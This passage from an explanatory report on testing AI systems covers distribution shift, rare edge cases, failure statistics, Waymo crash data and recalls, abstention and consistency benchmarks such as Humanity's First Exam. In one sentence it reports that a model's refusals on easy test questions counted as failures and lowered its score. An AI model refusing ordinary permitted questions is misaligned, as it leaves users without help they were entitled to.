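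Other tests also show this gap. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models pre-trained on large collections of tables, which can make predictions for a new table from labelled rows without further training. One task was to predict whether Americans in the South would vote, using data from the rest of the country. Another was to predict raised lead levels in children's blood in households at a different level of poverty. The models generally did worse in the new setting, where AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. The losses were smallest on the voting task and largest on the lead task, so the kind of change seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since a third task, on home loans, had only 278 test cases from the familiar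 setting, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 at best.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models that predict how physical systems develop, varying the speed and scale of the process separately from the complexity of its starting state. Increasing model size or pretraining often reduced errors more on familiar cases than on new ones. The researchers measured this gap as the ratio of error on new cases to error on familiar ones, which can rise even when both errors fall. If a larger model cuts its error on familiar cases from 10 to 5 and on new cases from 20 to 14, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.8. The larger model is less robust by that measure, but it is still the better choice for predicting new cases.

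Some of the apparent disagreement about model size arises because the tests that favour larger models mostly compare performance in the new setting, while the tests that count against them mostly compare performance in the new setting with performance in the old one. Together, the tests suggest that larger and more broadly trained models usually do better in new places than other models do, but still do worse there than in the original setting. Broad training has not stopped models from relying on shortcuts either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about images in which shortcuts lead to wrong answers, and the best result was 37.9%. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better on the same tests.

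### From training environments to real work

AI agents are often trained in an artificial environment, where a model practises a task many thousands of times and gets a reward for success. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that skills learned this way carry over very unevenly to new settings. He borrows the idea of a sim-to-real gap from robotics. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way. The floor stays still under a walking robot, but a simulation of hammering has to reproduce all the forces between hand and hammer, and a slight error in the simulation can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer.

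According to Lee, programming and mathematics resemble walking in this respect. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run elsewhere, and computers can check whether proofs written in the language Lean are valid. But most office work involves other people, whom developers can't simulate accurately. Lee therefore expects much slower change for lawyers, architects and salespeople than for programmers, and doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

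Lee's argument explains why the same model can solve famous mathematical problems and still be only moderately useful to a sales team. But it rests on examples and on AI's modest effect on most professions so far, which slow purchasing, regulation or habit could also explain. Lee himself notes that there has been no mass unemployment in software, where the sim-to-real gap is supposedly small, so employment is a poor measure of how well skills carry over. The division between the two kinds of work is also not clean, because automatic tests can check whether code runs, but people still have to judge whether it is good enough to keep. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests.

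Some of an agent's work in the benefits office would also be easier to simulate than the rest. Its developer could simulate the database exactly and let the agent practise entering deadlines. Simulated claimants would be less realistic, since real ones leave out their reference numbers, answer the wrong question, and enclose a letter from their landlord without explanation. A high success rate in the simulated office would therefore be good evidence that the agent can enter deadlines correctly, but weak evidence that it can handle letters from real claimants.

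### The tested population as part of the claim

If effectiveness can differ this much between offices or hospitals, a figure is incomplete unless it states the population it was measured in. Lin and colleagues take this view of self-driving cars, treating the roads, weather and traffic in which a company tested its cars as "part of the claim itself". Mukundan and colleagues apply a similar principle to decisions about people. An institution would have to show that its evidence applies to the people, circumstances, time period and working practices in question. If it couldn't, it would have to narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim.

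A test at one site is still useful to another if the report gives enough detail to judge which results carry over. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) recommends that evaluators of military AI also test on deliberately shifted data and tell operators the conditions under which they tested a model. *TRIAGE*, a framework for medical AI, calls for results from each site instead of only a pooled average. Based on the sepsis studies, a report should also define the outcome precisely, since the definition of sepsis changed the result, and say whether a site helped to develop or adjust the system before testing it.

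For the letter sorter, a sufficient statement could be short. The vendor tested it on 2,000 letters drawn at random from the May post of one office, which had also supplied the training letters. The sorter sent 1,764 of 1,800 typed letters, 144 of 180 handwritten letters and 18 of 20 urgent letters to the team that two clerks judged correct. All the letters were in English, and the vendor has not tested the sorter at any other office. With that statement and a count of its own post, the second office could have predicted before buying the sorter that about 91% of its letters would go to the right team. It would also have known that nobody had checked that prediction.

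## Edge cases: rare and difficult situations

The vendor's statement about the letter sorter is based on 1,800 typed letters but only 20 urgent ones, of which the sorter got 18 right. This makes the figure for urgent letters the least certain in the statement, even though someone can lose their home if the sorter gets one wrong. Most AI systems have the same problem, because tests contain few unusual cases and mistakes in some of those cases do the most damage.

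### Four meanings of "edge case"

People use the term "edge case" for several things. Some edge cases are merely rare. Only one letter in a hundred is urgent, but everyone in the benefits office knows that such letters exist and what they look like. Others are extreme, such as a sixty-page letter or one in pencil so faint that the scanner hardly picks it up.

An edge case can also be a combination of ordinary conditions. The office sends thousands of printed letters and receives hundreds of handwritten ones, but occasionally a claimant returns one of the office's own letters with a handwritten note across it. The sorter may read only the print and send the letter back to the team that wrote it. Other edge cases are ones nobody anticipated, such as a letter in Braille, which the scanner might record as a blank page.

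The office can test the sorter by collecting more urgent letters and by using fainter and fainter pencil until the sorter fails. Combinations are harder to test because their number grows quickly, and nobody can list the unanticipated cases. In any of these cases, how hard people find the task is a poor guide to whether an AI system will fail, since AI systems also fail on tasks that people find easy.

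### Weighting failures by their cost

Getting every urgent letter right, instead of 90% of them, would raise E by only 0.1 points, but it would prevent ten mistakes on urgent letters a month, or 120 a year.

To take account of the harm, the office can calculate the expected loss per letter:

L = Σₛ p(s) × [1 − g(s)] × c(s)

Here 1 − g(s) is the chance of failure in situation s, and c(s) is the average loss from a failure there, measured in money, staff hours or multiples of an ordinary mistake. If the office decides that misdirecting an urgent letter is 50 times as bad as misdirecting any other, it can compare its present sorter with the rival that never misdirects an urgent letter.

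| Situation | Cost of one failure | Present sorter: failures a month | Present sorter: cost | Rival: failures a month | Rival: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1 | 180 | 180 | 270 | 270 |
| Handwritten | 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Urgent | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 370 | 860 | 450 | 450 |

The rival makes 80 more mistakes a month but does about half as much damage. The figure of 50 is debatable, but the office doesn't need an exact figure to choose. The rival misdirects 90 more typed letters and ten fewer urgent ones, so it is the better choice if an urgent failure is more than nine times as bad as an ordinary one. Few people would say a missed eviction notice is less serious than that.

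*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. If one of them occurs in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again until it stops occurring. This rule is sensible, but a small test can miss such a failure. A sorter that misses one urgent letter in ten would still have about a 12% chance of catching all 20 urgent letters in a test.

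### How many cases it takes to measure a rare failure

The usual formula for a margin of error gives ±13 points for 18 successes out of 20, which puts the upper limit at an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 70% to 97%. The vendor's result is therefore compatible with a sorter that misses anywhere from 3% to 30% of urgent letters.

The benefits office wants at most one urgent letter in 1,000 to go astray. If the true rate of misses is r, the chance of getting n urgent letters in a row right is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is at most 0.001, the office needs a run so long that a sorter with exactly that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

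n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

At 100 urgent letters a month, testing the sorter on 3,000 takes 30 months. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 letters, or 47 months. Even a sorter that misses only one urgent letter in 10,000, ten times better than required, would have about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 3,000.

Archived letters could shorten the wait. Three years of letters include about 3,600 urgent ones, and the developer can use any that were kept out of training. But someone has to find them, and the search method affects which ones end up in the test. If a clerk searches for the word "eviction", the test will miss a letter that says "he's changing the locks on Friday" and include only letters that contain the search word, which are probably the easiest for the sorter as well.

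The same arithmetic gives a much more discouraging result for road deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using American drivers' record in 2013 as the standard.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
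| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the mileages assume 95% confidence, and those for showing a lower rate also assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The 8.8 billion miles are based on needing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths for a reasonably precise estimate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

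Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove driverless cars safe before the public used them. The required mileage depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Showing that they cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles, while showing that they halve the death rate would take roughly 1.1 billion by the same formula.

### What driverless cars' safety data show

Driverless taxis have since covered enough miles to answer part of the question. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

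The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have only about three deaths in 271 million miles at the rate given in Kalra and Paddock's report, and Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

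To make the comparison fairer, the company uses local crash records, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and publishes the data for others to check. But the comparison covers only surface streets, in places with little snow, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also pools results from many versions of the software. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the comparison is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

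Within those limits, the reduction in crashes still varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. They were in 88 rear-end crashes, against an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, so some of those 88 will be other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind.

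Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo has recalled its cars for several of these. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describes one that involved a combination of ordinary conditions. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove past the bus while children might have been crossing.

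Waymo's monitoring found the earliest known case on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Nobody was hit. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo had announced updates. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further cases from January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

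Waymo's claim about human drivers could still be right. The incident reports don't include how often its cars encountered a stopped school bus, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

Problems with closed freeway lanes were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones that spring. Some drove past signs closing the ramp, and others drove between the cones. In the cases involving cones, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo installed new software on the affected cars in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and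 a new recall covered all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November, the company's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

None of those 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, and the 95% figure excludes freeways. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on city streets but still unfit for freeways with roadworks.

Of the 13 spring cases, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. The formulas for rare failures assume that failures are independent. Clustered failures carry less information than the formulas imply, as do several test letters from one claimant, so a long run without a failure is weaker evidence of safety. The benefits office would face the same problem if an advice charity introduced a new template for eviction letters and the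 sorter misread every one.

### Ways of finding edge cases

The easiest method is to break down existing results. Singapore AISI recommends doing this by type of case and by the ability each case requires, then reading logs to find out why the weak groups fail. At the benefits office, a breakdown by length might show that the sorter does badly on letters of more than ten pages. But a breakdown can only use features that someone recorded, and scores for small groups are noisy. Suppose the office compares 40 groups of 20 letters, and the sorter's true success rate is 96.3% for every group. One or two groups will probably still score 85% or lower by chance. The office should therefore collect more letters of any type that scores badly before it asks the developer for a fix.

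A more systematic approach is to list the ways in which cases vary and make sure that the test covers them. If letters differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are handwritten or stained, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Testing them all would take a lot of work, but six well-chosen letters can cover all 180 combinations of values for any two features. Those six will expose any pair of conditions that always causes failure. They can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once or that happens only some of the time. The test also depends on the list of features, which could easily omit a rare one, such as whether the letter is in Braille.

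In a stress test, the evaluator deliberately makes cases harder. The office could blur a scan, crop the last lines, or add a paragraph about a neighbour's benefits to a letter about housing. This shows where the sorter starts to fail, but not how often real letters are that difficult. Artificial difficulties may also differ from real ones, since computer-generated blur doesn't look much like a coffee stain. Singapore AISI advises evaluators who generate test data to have experts check it and to compare it with real user logs and known edge cases.

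Simulation can produce rare situations as often as an evaluator wants. If a test uses situation s with frequency q(s) instead of its real frequency p(s), multiplying each result by p(s)/q(s) and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of E. For example, a test of 2,000 letters could include 1,000 urgent, 500 typed and 500 handwritten ones. The margin for urgent letters shrinks to ±1.9 points, while the margin for E grows only from ±0.8 to ±1.1. But the correction requires knowing p(s), and the results depend on how realistic the simulated cases are.

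Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to assess fatal crashes directly, so the company studied them in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people now. But the test includes only situations in which humans crashed, so it can't reveal new kinds of failure, such as a car that stops for a school bus and then drives past it.

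Incident reports reveal new kinds of failure because they come from real use. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents covers the construction zones in its entry *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026). An AI system wrote that entry's summary, so the recall report is a better source for details. Lin and colleagues point out that the crash reports NHTSA collects may be incomplete or unverified at first, that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and that several reports may describe the same one. Reports also miss failures that nobody notices, such as an urgent letter that sits in the wrong tray until the claimant gives up.

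### Operating domains and unfamiliar inputs

Once a developer knows that a system fails in certain conditions, the quickest remedy is often to exclude those conditions from its operating domain. The letter sorter's domain might be letters in English of up to ten pages. Someone then has to keep other letters out of the sorter, or the limit won't prevent those failures. Exclusion also lowers completeness. If the office excluded all handwritten letters, the sorter would make half as many mistakes, but clerks would have to sort another 900 letters a month.

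Such a boundary is harder to enforce on roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, while it worked on a permanent fix, used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These restrictions depend on the operator knowing where the water is. A month later, Claims Journal (2026) reported that another empty car had got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta during a storm, and that Waymo had suspended its service there.

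A system can also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs itself. A typical detector compares each new case with the training data and flags any case beyond a set distance. For instance, it might measure how far the model's internal representation of a letter is from those of the letters it trained on. This method can catch some cases that the developer didn't foresee.

Because unfamiliar cases are rare, even a good detector flags mostly familiar ones. Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 letters are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 40 unfamiliar letters and about 500 familiar ones. Checking them all takes a clerk four and a half hours a month, which is probably manageable for the office. But a self-driving car that stopped for every false alarm would be useless, and dangerous to the traffic behind it.

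Unfamiliarity is also different from difficulty. A letter on bright pink paper may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to sort, while a neatly typed letter that mentions an eviction only in its last line looks ordinary but can be hard to sort. Detection is also useless without a suitable response, as with the car in the April flood, which detected the water and drove into it.

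### Handing doubtful cases to a person

An AI system abstains when it declines a case and passes it to a person or a fallback. It can do this whenever its estimated chance of being right is low, even if the case is familiar. Waymo's cars do something similar when they contact a human agent for more information about an unusual situation.

Suppose the sorter's least confident 10% of letters contain 70% of its errors. If it hands those 1,000 letters to a clerk, it avoids 259 of its 370 errors. It makes the other 111 on the 9,000 letters it keeps, so its accuracy rises from 96.3% to 98.8%, but its completeness falls to 90%. A vendor that advertises only the 98.8% omits the fact that a clerk has to sort the other 10% of letters.

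The office cares about all 10,000 letters, including those the clerk sorts. Suppose the clerk gets 5% of the doubtful letters wrong, and the next most doubtful 10% contain another tenth of the sorter's errors.

| Letters handed over | Sorter's accuracy on the rest | Sorter's errors | Clerk's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 370 | 0 | 370 |
| 10% | 98.8% | 111 | 50 | 161 |
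| 20% | 99.1% | 74 | 100 | 174 |

Handing the most doubtful 10% of letters to the clerk prevents 209 errors. This takes the clerk about eight hours at half a minute a letter, and saves about 35 hours at ten minutes for each recovered letter. Handing over another 10% raises the sorter's measured accuracy further but produces more errors overall, because the clerk is worse than the sorter at those letters.

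On these figures, the sorter should hand a letter to the clerk when its own chance of error is more than five percentage points higher than the clerk's. If an urgent failure is 50 times as bad, the margin for a letter that is certainly urgent drops to a tenth of a percentage point. So the sorter should hand over almost anything that shows signs of urgency, even when it is fairly confident about the team. But if it confidently mistakes six of the ten urgent letters that go astray each month for routine post, it won't hand over those six.

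A language model can abstain by answering that it does not know. An evaluator can measure how readily it does so by calculating its guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and abstentions.

A model with a low guessing rate may know less than one with a high rate, and may even make more mistakes. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60% gives 12 wrong answers and leaves eight questions unanswered. A model that answers 50 correctly and has a guessing rate of 10% gives five wrong answers and leaves 45 unanswered. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer the first model. In the benefits office, where a wrong answer about a deadline could cost a claimant money, the second may be better. The office could also tell either model to say when it is unsure, and should then measure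 the rate again with that instruction, on its own questions.

### Cases that nobody anticipated

All these methods depend to some degree on what people have already thought of or seen. Critics of testing can fairly object that the worst failure may be one nobody has anticipated, and that no amount of work on known edge cases will reveal it.

A random sample can be used to estimate how common unseen kinds of cases are. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple method, which divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the size of the sample. If six kinds of letter appear exactly once among 2,000, about 0.3% of future letters, or 30 a month, will be of kinds that the sample did not contain. The office still would not know what those letters will be or how much harm they will do.

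The usual reply to the objection is that a system doesn't have to pass a test for every surprise if it fails safely and its operators notice failures quickly. Kalra and Paddock argue along these lines for pilot studies before widespread use, and for rules that regulators revise as they learn. Even so, they expect some uncertainty about safety to remain.

Waymo's recalls support this reply only in part. Monitoring found the school-bus fault within weeks of the software's wide release, and all the cars had an update eight weeks after the earliest known case. But incidents continued after the update, as they did after the June fix for construction zones. It is harder to confirm that a failure is gone than to find it, because proving a low failure rate takes as many cases after a fix as before it. A safe fallback can also be hard to design, because stopping when the software can't handle a situation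 is fairly safe on a side street but not in the fast lane of a freeway.

Monitoring therefore works best where people can see and reverse a failure before it does serious harm. A misdirected change of address meets that condition, but an eviction letter often doesn't, because the office may learn of the mistake only after the claimant has lost their home. For those letters, the office needs a safeguard that works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. It could require every team to open its post on the day it arrives and take any letter with a deadline that week to the right desk. This would not help if the scanner had classified the letter as a blank page.

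## Consistency across repeated tries and rewordings

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to reply to emails. The model's answers can vary between tries, so if two students in identical circumstances ask whether they can claim help with their rent, one could be told yes and the other no. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in New York City, where ten journalists asked the city's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different wrong answers.

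### Why answers vary

A language model writes its answer one piece (a word or part of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, about three students in ten get a no. The model then continues from the drawn word, so the rest of the email may justify the wrong answer as fluently as the right one.

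A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece, but its answers can still differ between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two pieces are almost equally probable, this small change can determine which one the software takes. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and their agents still succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another.

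Rewording a question changes the probability of every answer a model could give. The most probable answer usually stays the same, but it can change if it was only slightly ahead. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning. After rewording, the 15 agents' success rates were between 76% and 96% of their original level, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results. Most agents handled broken tools and error messages better than new wording. Rewording lowered success rates most on open-ended research tasks, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a quite different web search. It had less effect in simulated customer service because only a few actions are possible there.

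### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two measures for repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each try at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An evaluator doesn't know p, so they run the task n times, count the successes c, and look at every possible group of k tries among the n:

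pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose the model answers the student's question six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. All 15 groups contain at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Five groups contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 33%. The ordinary success rate is 83%.

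Estimates for a single task are very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, and concludes that there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula behind the 2.2% figure is right on average over many sets of ten trials, but its estimate from any one set can be far off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that success on every observed try doesn't establish a true rate of 100%. Six successes out of six are compatible with a rate as low as 61%. Evaluators therefore average over many tasks.

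The gap between average pass@3 and average pass^3 shows how much of the failure is random. A sorter that always fails on the same letters has no gap, whereas one with an 80% chance of sorting each letter correctly has a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 51%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, programming agents' pass^3 scores were a half to a third of their pass@3 scores. The gap can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on analyses that end in a decision, and on one type of task, 11 of 13 agents never got any task right on all three attempts. On another type, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so its failures there were not random.

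### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most thorough test of consistency on easy questions. It measures how often leading models fail at things that most people can do. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

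The researchers drew up a list of 23 elementary skills based on blunders by AI models that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions, each testing one skill. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable by common sense, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. For each original question, the researchers wrote variants that changed names, the order of clauses or details of the picture but kept the logic and difficulty. They kept only the variants that also made at least one model fail.

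This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people then answered each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or web search. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and another 115 because an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or unfaithful variants. They also removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, covering 20 of the 23 skills.

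People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, typically in about a minute. The researchers attributed all the misses to human error. But 90.8% overstates human accuracy, because the final set excluded every question that two or more of the four people had failed. On all 315 originals, people scored 80.3%.

Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, without tools. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, so they made fewer mistakes than the people did. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

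### What the 16-answer score shows

The drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered at random over the families, and never failed the others, 0.97⁴, or 89%, of families would be free of errors. The observed 85.8% is much closer to 89% than to 61%, so the top models' errors cluster on particular questions. Lower-ranked models' errors cluster in the same way.

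| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The clustering is only partial. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest comes from questions that it got right only some of the time.

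Errors cluster much less within families. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its siblings, and in most of the families where a leading model failed at all, it failed on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together drew only 11. The models evidently had the skill, and some detail of that variant defeated them. For someone testing a system, this means that a right answer to one question is weak evidence about a near-identical one. (The variants are more than rewordings, since many have a new picture and a new answer.)

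Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but models also got image questions wrong about twice as often as text questions. More reasoning before the answer helped little with images. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-answer score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. An AI model assigned the causes of the errors, and a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time, so the overall breakdown is probably right.

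People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic. This helps the benefits office if a clerk checks the model's work, because the clerk and the model will often fail on different things. The clerk should check the scanned forms and leave the arithmetic to the model.

These scores don't measure how often a model fails on everyday questions. Every question was included because some model had failed it or the original it came from, so the failure rate is likely to be higher than in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the questions were finished, so the filtering mostly used older models and is less likely to have put any one of the 18 at an unfair disadvantage. Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's 16-answer score by about four points. Nobody tested people on the variants or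 asked them the same question four times, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

### Accuracy and reliability in the Princeton study

An agent has to act, whereas answering a question about a picture takes one step. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact by searching the web and reading files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 165 GAIA tasks and, of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, only the 26 in which an earlier audit had found no errors. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. The first version of the study covered 14 models and, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), more than 500 benchmark runs.

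Twelve measures cover four aspects of reliability. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is whether performance holds up under rewordings and faults, and predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The researchers combined the first three into an overall reliability score and reported safety separately, because rare but severe harm could be obscured in an average.

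Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, while reliability rose only a little. The final version of the study adds models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds the same pattern. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, where those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer agents' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better a guide to which of their answers were wrong.

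The final version also corrects an error that had made agents look less consistent than they were. The original formula gave a task a consistency score of zero unless all five runs agreed. The corrected score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now gets 0.36, and one that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. The researchers also found that agents could look up some of GAIA's answers, and blocked them from doing so. Their main conclusion was the same after both corrections.

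The consistency score measures agreement between runs, so consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20% accuracy scores 0.72 for consistency, and one with 75% accuracy scores 0.64. Suppose a new model succeeds four times out of five at a task that its predecessor always failed. Its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer it. Its pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five of five tries, rises from zero to about 33%. Part of the lag in reliability therefore comes from a deliberate choice to measure it separately from accuracy, and a buyer who needs tasks to succeed every time should also look at pass^k.

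On the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam, consistent success has kept up with accuracy. From OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, the error rate on a single try fell about sixfold, from 12.8% to 2.2%, and so did the share of families with at least one error in 16 answers, from 45.8% to 7.6%. That comparison involves one company's models and no agents, so it doesn't refute the Princeton finding. The Princeton finding rests on two benchmarks and doesn't include the models of late 2026. Even an agent's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±17 points when it is measured on only 26 customer-service tasks.

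In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they might be wrong. One is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that work alone where the stakes are high. For the benefits office, with 10,000 letters a month, that means between ten mistakes a month and one every ten months. They also note that if the trend in their results continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

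### Tasks with many steps

Small error rates matter more when an agent has to get many things right in a row. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

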